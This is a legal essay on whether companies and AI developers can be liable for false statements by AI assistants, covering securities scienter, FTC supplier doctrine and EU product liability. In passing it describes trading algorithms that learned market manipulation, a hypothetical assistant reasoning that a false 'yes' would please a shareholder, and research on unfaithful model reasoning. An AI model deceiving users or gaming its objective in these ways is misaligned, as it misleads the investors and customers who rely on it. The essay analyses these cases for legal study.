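In a 2010 civil case against Science Applications International Corporation, the D.C. Circuit refused to combine what individual employees knew to decide what the company knew. The company advised the federal nuclear regulator and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but other parts of the business worked with firms that had a stake in the advice. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false claims for public money. The trial judge had told the jury that the company's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the jury found it liable.

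The appeals court set that verdict aside because the instruction let the government prove scienter by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who might never have been in contact with one another. The decision is especially damaging to the theory because the False Claims Act does not require an intent to defraud. If employees' separate knowledge cannot be added up under that law, it is harder to justify adding it up in a securities case, where courts demand a guilty state of mind. The judges did accept that the government might be able to show deliberate ignorance or recklessness if a company's own structure kept it from learning that its claims were false.

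### One announcement under every test

These rules can lead to different results for the retailer's announcement. In each version below, the chief executive tells investors that every product is certified and honestly believes it. The versions differ only in who else knew about the lost certificates. The entries show whether the company could have scienter.

| Test | The manager who drafted the sentence knew | The finance chief knew and let the statement stand | Only a buyer with no role in the statement knew | The facts were split and nobody knew |
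|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker only | No | No | No | No |
| *Southland* | Yes | Only in special circumstances | No | No |
| *Omnicare* list | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Dynex* and *Jackson* | Yes | Probably only if he helped spread it | No | No |
| One person's words plus another's knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full sum of knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for the drafting manager assumes that she meant to deceive investors for the company's benefit, or was severely reckless. If she was sabotaging the chief executive out of spite, Posner's reasoning about the embezzler suggests that the company would not be liable. The "yes" for the finance chief under the *Omnicare* list is the least certain, because the *General Cable* decision may mean that his knowledge counts but his state of mind does not.

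The size of the falsehood can also change the result. If a fifth of the products have lost their certificates, a careless mistake is at least as likely as a lie. If none of the products has ever had one, the announcement resembles the million SUVs, and a court in New York or Chicago might well infer that someone who approved it knew. The investors could then get past the first stage even if nobody knew. They should lose at trial once that became clear, but the retailer might settle long before.

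### Should separate pieces of knowledge add up?

The argument for the bottom row of the table has four premises:

1. A company decides how to divide work and information among its employees.
2. What an employee learns on the job counts as the company's knowledge.
3. A company that knows several facts separately knows what they show together.
4. A company that makes a statement while knowing that it is false has scienter.

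It would follow that the retailer committed fraud even in the version where nobody knew.

The first premise is broadly true, though no large company could avoid dividing information. The retailer's buyers and stock controllers do different jobs because shops normally divide the work that way, not because someone wanted to keep information from the chief executive.

Lawyers accept the second premise for many purposes. If a customer tells a shop's clerk about a dangerous heater, the shop can't later deny knowing about it because the clerk forgot to tell the manager. But the Fifth Circuit distinguished this kind of imputed knowledge from the state of mind that fraud requires, which someone must actually have. The premise is sound only if it means that the law may hold the company responsible for what the clerk heard, not that the company was thinking about the heater.

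The third premise is the weakest. The buyer knows that a supplier is uncertified, and the stock controller knows what that supplier makes, but nobody has put the two facts together, so nobody knows that the chief executive is wrong. A supporter of the argument could answer that the retailer's software would have matched the two records in seconds. That may well show that the company should have known, but failing to find out is ordinarily negligence. It becomes recklessness only if the danger of misleading investors was obvious.

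The step from knowledge to intent in the fourth premise is too quick. The Sixth Circuit accepted that Omnicare knew about its audit results and still found no strong inference of fraud. Posner wrote that "Intent to deceive is not a corporate attribute", but he did not think the idea of shared intent was absurd. When a panel of judges agrees on a decision, the decision expresses the panel's intent even if the judges have different reasons. The retailer's employees made no such agreement. The buyer and the stock controller didn't even know the chief executive was going to speak.

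A better argument for counting the combined knowledge of everyone in the company is that, if only the speaker's knowledge counts, a company can benefit from keeping its speakers ignorant. Erickson points out that a corporate structure that blocks the flow of information can encourage fraud and also keep anyone who speaks for the company from having scienter. She proposes that courts treat a company's structure and compliance efforts as possible evidence of its intent.

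This is a real problem, but adding up all employees' knowledge is a crude solution. An executive who deliberately keeps bad news from the chief executive may already have scienter, and the *Omnicare* list or the D.C. Circuit's point about deliberate ignorance can deal with many such cases. Adding up everyone's knowledge would also catch the retailer whose buyer and stock controller simply never spoke to each other. Companies would then probably tell investors less, since any employee might know something that contradicted an announcement.

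Investors would also gain little from the extra liability. Erickson reports that typical settlements recover less than 3% of investors' losses, and the company's present shareholders bear part of the cost. The theory is more persuasive when a law gives a company a specific duty to gather information, as the reporting rule did for the bank. For ordinary fraud, the rule that someone must have known seems right, as long as courts do not require investors to name that person before they can see the company's files.

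### Liability to investors without scienter

The split over scienter matters less when a company is selling its own securities. Two provisions of the Securities Act of 1933, which governs such sales, can make the company liable even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone.

Section 11 covers registration statements, the documents that companies file with the SEC before offering securities to the public. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that it needed to include, people who bought the securities can sue the company that issued them (the issuer) without proving scienter or even carelessness. Directors and the banks that sell the offering can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably, but the issuer cannot use this due diligence defence. If the retailer had put "all our products are certified" in its registration statement,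 every entry in its column of the table would be "yes", including the version where nobody knew.

Omnicare itself faced claims under both laws in a separate lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit dismissed the investors' section 10(b) claims but revived their section 11 claims in a later appeal. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog explains that the court held section 11 to impose strict liability, so the investors did not need to allege that anyone knew the statements were false. *Sixth Circuit Holds that Statements of Opinion Need Not be Knowingly False*, by Robbins Geller, a firm that represents investors, notes that the section 10(b) claims required knowing or reckless misconduct.

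In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowed the Sixth Circuit's ruling because Omnicare had expressed a belief that its contracts were lawful. A sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If the retailer wrote "we believe our products are certified", investors would have to show that the retailer did not believe this, that the sentence contained a false fact, or that a reasonable investor would have assumed the retailer had checked more than it did.

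Strict liability under section 11 is also limited. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Tracing can be impossible once older and newer shares trade together. The issuer can reduce or avoid damages by proving that something other than the falsehood caused the share price to fall.

Section 17(a) of the same Act applies more broadly to the offer or sale of securities, but most courts allow only the government to enforce it. Paragraph (1) prohibits schemes to defraud and requires scienter. The Supreme Court decided in 1980 that paragraphs (2) and (3) do not require it, so the SEC can bring a civil case under them for negligence. Paragraph (2) prohibits obtaining money or property through a material falsehood or misleading omission. Paragraph (3) prohibits conduct that "operates or would operate" as a fraud on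 the buyer, which the Court read as referring to the effect on investors, not the seller's state of mind.

Rule 10b-5 contains almost the same phrase about how conduct "operates", but it requires scienter because the statutes differ. The SEC wrote Rule 10b-5 under section 10(b), which covers only "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the rule could not go further than that section.

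Under a negligence standard, the SEC could argue that a reasonably careful retailer would have compared its list of suppliers with its list of certificates before telling people who were buying its shares that everything was certified. It would not have to decide whether the buyer's and the stock controller's knowledge adds up to a guilty mind, but what each of them knew would still be useful evidence, because it would show how easily the company could have discovered the mistake. But if the chief executive made the claim on an ordinary investor call while the retailer was not offering any securities, neither section 11 nor section 17(a) would normally apply, and the shareholders would again have to prove scienter.

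## Can a company have a guilty mind about what its assistant says?

In the original example, the retailer's assistant, not its chief executive, told a shareholder that all the products were certified. Nobody at the retailer chose those words or believed them, but a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 still requires scienter.

The rule covers few of the mistakes assistants make. It concerns deception connected with buying or selling securities, so the customer with the heater can't use it, even if she owns shares in the retailer. The shareholder can sue only if she bought or sold shares after reading the answer, because the Supreme Court limited private claims to buyers and sellers in 1975. She would also struggle to prove reliance. An answer in one chat window is unlikely to have moved the share price, so the usual presumption would hardly help her, and she would have to show that she traded because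 of the answer.

Companies can also use AI to draft the documents that investors read. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on a corporate law blog, considers whether the AI could have scienter if such a document is false. Drafting is an easier case than the chat, because people normally review and sign a company's filings, and a court can ask what they knew. A court can also ask what people knew when a company exaggerates what its AI can do or hides the risks. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) counts these cases together with those about algorithm failures, and finds that the total has risen from a handful a year to over a dozen.

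### A statement without a speaker

Suppose one of the retailer's buyers knows that a fifth of the products have lost their certificates, but has nothing to do with the assistant. If only the speaker's state of mind counts, the shareholder's claim fails, because no person spoke. Treating the software as an employee doesn't solve the problem. An employer is liable for an employee's fraud, but as Cooper and colleagues point out, whether there was a fraud still depends on the employee's intentions.

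The *Southland* test covers people other than the speaker. Nobody ordered or approved this sentence, but people supplied the assistant's documents and instructions. If an investor relations manager gave the assistant a product list she knew was out of date, so that shareholders would hear good news, her state of mind would probably count, but the buyer's would not.

The *Omnicare* list includes managers who tolerate a false statement. This matters more for an assistant than for a speech, because an assistant can repeat its mistake the next day. A senior manager who reads the transcript, knows the answer is false and leaves the assistant running would be on the list. Even under *Southland*, a court might say that the manager had approved the later answers.

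Shareholders lose an inference that would have helped them against a human speaker. In Posner's example, a company announces a million imaginary car sales, and a court can infer a guilty mind because somebody must have approved the announcement. If an assistant told a shareholder the same thing, the most likely explanation would be a malfunction. A more absurd falsehood from an assistant is weaker evidence that a person was behind it.

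Only a rule that combines the company's words with any employee's knowledge would clearly make the retailer liable for the answer. Assistants often misstate things that the company's staff know, such as its return period, so under that rule almost any error about the company's own affairs could become fraud if an investor relied on it.

### What an error rate tells the company

Now suppose the retailer tested the assistant before launch by asking it 500 questions about environmental standards, and 10 answers were wrong. A lawyer for the shareholder could argue that the testers' knowledge counts as the company's, so the retailer knew some answers would be false and was reckless about each false answer when it launched the assistant anyway.

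What the company knew depends on what the testers measured. If they measured errors only on questions about returns, they learned little about how often the assistant is wrong about certificates. The 2% rate for environmental questions is an average, so it could hide a pattern. If all 10 errors concerned products from one supplier, the testers had learned something much more specific than that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

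The step from an error rate to recklessness is the hardest to defend. If shareholders ask 1,000 such questions a year, the retailer should expect about 20 false answers and can be practically certain of at least one, yet it can be 98% confident in any particular answer, other things being equal. Newspaper editors also know they will print some errors this year, and nobody calls them reckless about every article. But a grocer who sells 1,000 jars labeled "no nuts", knowing 20 of them contain nuts, is plainly reckless, even though any one jar is probably safe.

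The difference is that the grocer runs a serious risk for almost no benefit and could stop selling the jars, so the percentage alone can't settle the question. For recklessness, the Fifth Circuit also requires an extreme departure from ordinary care. A retailer that found a 2% rate, fixed what it could and kept monitoring would hardly qualify. A retailer might qualify if it found a 40% rate on certificates and could have displayed the certificate register instead.

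Australian law sets a stricter test for people who take part in someone else's misleading conduct. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), two judges of the High Court confirmed that such a person must know that the statement is false. Knowing facts from which they could have worked this out is not enough, unless they deliberately avoided finding out. An error rate is even weaker evidence, because nobody could work out from it that a particular answer was false.

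American courts have disagreed about how closely plaintiffs must tie a company's internal information to its statements. In 2017 and 2018, cryptocurrency miners were buying NVIDIA's gaming chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described cryptocurrency as a small part of the business. Demand from miners then collapsed, the company cut its forecasts, and its share price fell 28.5% in two trading days. Investors sued, relying partly on former employees who described the company's sales data and Huang's access to them. The trial judge dismissed the case because the investors had not tied the contents of the data to particular statements. The Ninth Circuit revived the claims against NVIDIA and Huang because it found the employees' accounts detailed enough.

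The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* that general allegations about internal documents can't establish scienter by themselves, but that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled otherwise. The Court dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without deciding the question.

A test report on an assistant is an internal document too. The shareholder would have to show what the report contained about certificates and who had read it before she got her answer. The investors suing NVIDIA alleged that its data contradicted what Huang was telling the public. The shareholder's case would be harder, because an average error rate would contradict only a claim that the assistant is always right, not the claim that all the products are certified.

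The SEC had an easier route against NVIDIA because its charges included violations of the two parts of section 17(a) that do not require scienter. In 2022 NVIDIA agreed to pay US$5.5 million, without admitting or denying the agency's findings, over its failure to disclose the effect of cryptocurrency mining in two quarterly reports.

The outcome also depends on who received the test report. If it reached the executive who approved the launch, the shareholder can rely on that executive's knowledge and doesn't need the testers'. If it stayed with the testers, a court following *Southland* would probably disregard their knowledge unless they had also supplied the assistant's information. *General Cable* suggests a further difficulty, since a court may treat the company as knowing what an employee knew without also treating it as reckless.

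### The programmer's knowledge

A Singapore contract case gives some support to the idea that knowing about a type of error can be enough. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by software. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the software to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin per unit when there were hardly any other orders. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine caused that situation, and the exchange's software bought ether for some customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, but Quoine argued in its defence that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known it.

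The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at Boonen's knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Even without foreseeing the exact fault, it would have been enough if he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price and had designed the program to exploit such mistakes. The majority found that he had not, and B2C2 won.

By that reasoning, a retailer could know about a false answer that nobody there had seen. If its managers learned that the assistant tended to give shareholders false reassurance, and kept it running because that reassurance supported the share price, they would come close to what the court described. Knowing about the tendency without meaning to exploit it would not be enough.

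The court limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An assistant's answers usually vary, and even if the retailer set it to give the same answer every time, no programmer would have decided what it should tell shareholders about certificates. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

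Judge Mance, dissenting, proposed asking what B2C2 would have thought had it known the circumstances at the time of the trades. Its staff realized the next morning that something was badly wrong. The retailer would fare much worse under this test, because its buyer would have spotted the false answer immediately. The company would also be treated as knowing what it would have known if someone had been watching, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of actual guilt.

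### Why a company might prefer not to test

If test results can help to prove scienter, a company that cares only about avoiding lawsuits may prefer not to test its assistant. Suppose an untested assistant would cost 100 investors US$1,000 each, and a US$20,000 testing programme would reduce the number of victims to 10. Testing is worthwhile because it prevents US$90,000 of losses. But if only a company that has tested can be held liable, a company that doesn't test pays nothing, while one that does pays for the tests and perhaps another US$10,000 in damages. Under strict liability, the company would pay US$100,000 if it didn't test and US$30,000 if it did.

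The law already limits the advantage of ignorance by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. The Singapore judges called it "Nelsonian knowledge", after the British admiral who is said to have raised a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. But the rule applies only to someone who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, so a retailer that never thought to test its assistant on shareholders' questions is merely careless.

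Under strict liability, a company can't avoid damages by staying ignorant. But it still has some incentive to stay ignorant if a court can increase the penalty because of what the company knew, as Australian judges can. A test report that showed problems could then raise the penalty if nobody acted on it.

Another solution is to make testing a defence. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would have removed the scienter requirement when someone's AI system broke securities law, unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent it (Rauterberg, 2025, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*). Under the bill, the retailer's tests would have supported its defence rather than the shareholder's case. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

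Experiments by Rauterberg and colleagues partly inspired the bill. They trained trading algorithms solely to make a profit in a simulated market. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the average market price. The algorithms learned to trade at a loss to move that average, because they gained more on the contract than they lost on the trades. A human who did this deliberately would probably be guilty of market manipulation, which requires intent, but nobody had instructed the algorithms to do it.

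### Finding intent in the design

Erickson's proposal, which she calls structural scienter, would also give companies less reason to stay ignorant. It would treat a company's structure and compliance efforts as evidence of its intent. She models it partly on the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which consider a compliance programme when scoring a company's culpability. She wants companies to have an incentive to prevent fraud that is neither too weak nor too strong. Under her proposal, a retailer that launched an assistant for investors without testing it, keeping transcripts or making anyone responsible for complaints would be creating evidence against itself.

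But a company may lack these controls because it wanted to stay ignorant or because nobody thought of them, and their absence looks the same in both cases. Unless a court can tell the two apart, structural scienter risks becoming a negligence standard.

The Australian law professor Elise Bant has a bolder theory, called systems intentionality. She argues that a company reveals its intentions through the systems it adopts and operates, so a court can identify those intentions without first finding a guilty employee. Two High Court judges, Gordon and Edelman, drew on her work in *Productivity Partners*.

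The case concerned a college that sold online courses paid for with government loans. Agents recruited students on commission, and the college knew that some agents misled people into enrolling. As safeguards, staff phoned applicants without the agent present, and the college withdrew any students it could not reach before they became liable for the loan. About half of those enrolled dropped out or were withdrawn before becoming liable. In September 2015 the college abolished both safeguards to increase its revenue. Its monthly income from the loan scheme rose from about A$326,000 in August to A$18.9 million in December. Of the roughly 6,000 students who enrolled after the change and became liable for a loan, 86.5% never logged in to the course.

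The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. Justice Gordon answered that corporations "think" and act through systems, and inferred the college's intention from its decision to remove safeguards that it knew were effective. Justice Edelman added that a court can attribute the actions of automated processes to a company if senior people authorized the system that produced them. He also distinguished intention from foresight. A company intends a result if it chooses that result as an end or as a means, and its belief that the result is inevitable is only evidence of that choice. The college had chosen unsuitable enrolments as a means of making money.

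In YourLifeChoices' *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, Bant writes that the High Court found that corporations think and act directly through their systems, and that the consequences extend to wrongdoing through AI. The decision was less unified than that suggests. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot found it enough that the college intended to regain market share and took advantage of people who should not have been enrolled. The case also concerned a ban on unconscionable conduct that expressly covers "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", wording that Rule 10b-5 lacks. Bant (2024) is more cautious in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, where she writes that the two judges' reasoning is arguably general enough to apply across civil and criminal law.

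One way to apply Edelman's distinction to assistants is to ask whether the company's plan would still have worked without the harmful results. The college's plan would not have worked, because much of the money came from students who should never have enrolled. The retailer would prefer that its assistant made no mistakes, so false answers are a foreseeable but unintended side effect. The answer changes if the assistant originally declined questions about certificates and the retailer removed that restriction because false reassurance was good for the share price. It could also change if the retailer kept adjusting the assistant to use whatever wording led people to buy shares, and saw that this wording was often false.

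The trading algorithms are harder to classify. Their designers set profit as the goal, and the software learned to pursue it by manipulating the market. Edelman would apply the concept of intention to a system as if it were a person. The system arguably intended to manipulate the market if it includes the trained software, but it did not if it includes only the procedures that people set up around the software.

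In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, he argues, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. He adapts the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory if he relies on it the way other people rely on what they remember.

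This theory works best if the assistant checked the certificate register, found that some certificates were missing and still told the shareholder that everything was certified. The register would then resemble the notebook, because the assistant was using it when it answered. The comparison would be weak if the register sat on a server the assistant could not reach, since a notebook serves as memory only if its owner consults it. Even in the stronger case, the theory establishes knowledge more easily than intent, because a company that "knew" the truth through its register and contradicted it through its assistant may have been confused rather than dishonest.

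### Texas looks for an aim

These theories make corporate intent easier to find, and Texas has an AI law that depends on it. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, though unequal effects alone do not prove that intent under the law. None of its prohibitions covers misleading statements as such, so the false answer about certificates would fall under other laws.

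The Texas law addresses the incentive not to test. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the law, may respond to a complaint by demanding the company's performance measurements and a list of the system's known limitations. Such records might help to prove recklessness in a securities case, but they would rarely be enough under the Texas law, because a company can know that its system sometimes encourages self-harm without aiming for that result.

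A drawback of such a broad defense is that a company that discovers a violation by testing appears to be protected even if it is slow to repair the system. A regulator could argue, however, that the company's later conduct is a new violation.

### If the model's reasoning mentions misleading someone

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose the retailer's log contains the line, "A fifth of the products are uncertified, but this shareholder will be happier with a yes." In an employee's email, that line would be strong evidence of fraud.

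Existing authority only indirectly addresses whether a model's state could count as the company's own intent. The American tests require a person whose state of mind can be attributed to the company, and a model is not a person in law. The Singapore trial judge left the question of how to treat more autonomous AI to future cases. Edelman's reasoning would let a court attribute an automated system's actions to the company, but he based his finding of intention on what the college had done to its safeguards, not on anything a machine had written. Cooper and colleagues expect no single answer, because the law uses intent in so many ways.

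Such text also may not reliably describe how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), slipped hints into test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A sentence about pleasing the shareholder might describe a real cause of the false answer, or it might only resemble the way people explain themselves. If there were no such sentence, that would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to please the shareholder.

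The log could still be valuable evidence even if no one decides whether a model can intend something. It would show that the assistant had been given the correct information, so the error was probably not caused by a missing document. If the retailer's software flagged such lines and a manager ignored them, the shareholder could rely on the manager's state of mind in the ordinary way.

Treating the line itself as the company's confession would create the same problem as treating test results that way. The retailer could avoid creating this evidence by choosing a model that doesn't display its reasoning or by deleting the logs, and its engineers would then lose one of their better ways to find out why the assistant misled people.

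## When the developer supplies another firm's assistant

Another firm built the model behind the retailer's assistant, and that firm's engineers can probably do more than the retailer's staff to stop the model from guessing. If a developer answers the public directly, as Google did in the Munich case, a court can treat it as the speaker. But the customer with the heater dealt only with the retailer and may not know the developer's name.

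The developer can still be held responsible in two ways. The customer or a regulator can pursue the developer directly, under rules on helping others to mislead people or on selling defective products. Or the retailer can pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer, and whether it succeeds depends mostly on their contract.

### Supplying the means to deceive

Under an American doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", a firm violates section 5 of the FTC Act if it gives others the means to mislead the public. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had sold retailers garments falsely labelled as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Court still held the company responsible because it had equipped the retailers to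 defraud shoppers.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. In a 1963 case, a supplier gave retailers a misleading list price, which they repeated to shoppers.
- A supplier provides an inherently deceptive product or service. Past cases concerned mislabelled art and game boards made for illegal lotteries in shops.
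- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate section 5. A clockmaker called Waltham, for example, licensed its famous trademark to a firm that made people believe Waltham had manufactured its clocks. Waltham knew this and did nothing.

Ferguson points out that the FTC and the courts have described the doctrine inconsistently, sometimes as liability for the supplier's own wrong and sometimes as a form of aiding and abetting. The difference matters to a developer because someone who aids and abets a wrong is usually liable only if they knew about it.

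### The review generator

The FTC applied the doctrine to generative AI in September 2024, when it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing service, of supplying the means to deceive. One of the service's 43 functions wrote customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, these reviews often contained important details that the user had not supplied. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet had a shinier coat and was shedding less.

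Some subscribers generated so many reviews that it is hard to find an innocent explanation. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 reviews each, and one of them produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month. The FTC alleged that the function had little or no legitimate use and that offering it was an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the agency banned it for 20 years from selling a review generator.

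Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who dissented, later became the FTC's chairman. On 22 December 2025, the agency set the order aside with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first action under a presidential plan requiring it to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

The agency now concluded that its complaint fitted none of the three situations. It had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material. The review function was not inherently deceptive, because an honest customer could use it to draft a review and then correct it. The agency also had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that subscribers were using the reviews to break the law. The unfairness claim also failed, partly because the complaint did not adequately show that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury.

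The original complaint had a serious gap because it did not identify any published fake review. McDowell and Gorecki, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, had noted that the agency normally brings such a claim alongside one about an underlying deception. But the usage records were better evidence than the reversal suggests, because a company that sees one subscriber generate tens of thousands of reviews of replica handbags has at least some reason to suspect that they are meant to deceive.

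The reversal is a weak precedent for developers. No court ruled on the case, and a later commission could take a different view. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) reports that in the previous 25 years the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify an order rather than cancel it. The law firm also expects that states may do more of the enforcement under their own consumer laws.

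### An assistant that invents claims for an honest shop

Rytr's case concerned users who might want to deceive people, whereas the retailer wants its assistant to give the correct return period. The retailer still violates section 5 if the assistant misleads customers about something that matters to them, because section 5 does not require intent. For the third situation, the developer would therefore need to know, or have reason to know, only that the assistant would mislead people, not that the retailer was dishonest.

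The rule on deceptive marketing material is the most natural one to try against the developer. In the 1963 case, the retailers repeated a false price that came from the supplier. Here, the retailer's website displayed a false "60 days" that came from the developer's model. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it treated the reviews as something customers might create with Rytr's tool. That description fits the retailer less well, because nobody there asked for a sentence about 60 days or chose to publish one.

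The developer could reply that it supplied the model, not the misleading answer. The retailer chose the documents, wrote the instructions and decided to let the assistant discuss returns. In a 1999 case, the FTC said that the originator of a false statement is liable if it passes the statement on "with knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". A developer has reason to expect that its model will deceive somebody, but nobody at the company had seen this answer or passed it on.

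If that general expectation were enough, the developer would be liable for almost every false answer its model gave in any shop. The FTC has been reluctant to go that far. When it drafted a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, commenters warned that one provision would impose strict liability on suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The agency removed the provision and in 2024 proposed a version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their products would be used for impersonation.

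Ferguson compares Rytr's tool to pencils, paper and word processors, which people can use to write false advertisements. The comparison is less convincing for the heater, because the assistant supplies the false figure and a pencil does not. But a shop's AI assistant is not inherently deceptive either, since most of its answers may be correct and useful.

The developer would be in a much weaker position if it learned of a specific problem. Suppose several shops report that their assistants have started making up return periods, and the developer traces the fault to its latest update but leaves the update in place. It would then resemble Waltham, which knew how its licensee was misleading people and let it continue. The FTC would have a reasonable case over the false answers given after the developer found the fault, though probably not over the first one.

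### Strict liability for the shop, knowledge for its helper

Australian law more clearly separates the person who misleads from the person who helps. Accessory liability means liability for helping or equipping someone else to break the law. In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), a company called Treasureway sold a business through an agent, Ross Lucas's company. Treasureway's director gave Lucas false information about the business, and it reached the buyers. According to Case Judgments, the trial judge found that the agent company had unwittingly broken the ban on misleading conduct. Lucas himself was not liable as an accessory, because he neither knew the information was false nor had reason to suspect it. The High Court agreed.

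Liability for the main wrong is therefore strict, but someone who helps with it is liable only if they know the essential facts. The case note *Yorke v. Lucas; Hamilton v. Whitehead* highlights that the judges took this requirement from criminal law, although the ban on misleading conduct carried only civil remedies. The law firm JWS (2024) reports that the High Court unanimously endorsed the rule when it decided *Productivity Partners*, the case about the college that removed its enrolment safeguards.

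To be an accessory, the retailer's developer would have to know both that the assistant was promising 60 days and that the real period was 14. A firm whose model serves thousands of shops will rarely know either fact. But if the retailer sent it a transcript and a copy of the policy, the developer would know both. Whether it was then "involved" in later false answers would depend on what it did to help or stop them.

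The agent company's case suggests another way to hold a developer liable. The company was liable for its own conduct towards the buyers, even though it had only repeated what its client told it. If the chat window carried the developer's name and invited shoppers to rely on the developer's expertise, a court might find that the developer, as well as the retailer, was making the statements to them. The developer could then be strictly liable without being an accessory. This argument is weak if shoppers see only the retailer's brand.

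The High Court also held that a company does not mislead people by passing on false information if it is apparent that the company is not the source and disclaims any belief in the information, as Legal Helpdesk Lawyers explain. The retailer could hardly use this exception for its own returns policy.

### Software as a defective product

European product liability law can hold the developer liable without proof of knowledge or carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that businesses place on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even if people use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

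A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe. In a technically complex case, a court can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

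The retailer could also count as a manufacturer, because the directive includes firms that present themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name on it. If the retailer gives the assistant its own brand, an injured customer might claim the full amount from either firm. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the retailer's assistant and not the model.

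None of this helps with the 60-day answer. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from one of these harms. The customer has a working heater that she does not want, so she has lost only money.

Suppose instead that the assistant wrongly tells her she can dry towels on the heater, and a fire destroys her curtains. That is property damage, but the developer could also argue that the directive does not count information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

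The developer could argue that a false answer about towels is also just bad advice. The customer could reply that the newspaper only printed an author's words, whereas the assistant's software produced the answer, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger, since a dangerous AI system should not be exempt from the rules merely because its output is text. But the directive does not settle the point, and no court has yet applied it to such a case.

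The directive also depends on national laws, and many of them are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three member states that had completed theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

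### The law the EU dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims outside contract law. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lists the proposal's main tools as a duty to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions about breach of duty and causation. These would have made it easier to prove that a developer was at fault, without making the developer strictly liable.

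The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason, "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and adds that the proposal's prospects already looked poor before American criticism of EU regulation that month. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

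A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A centre-right member answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

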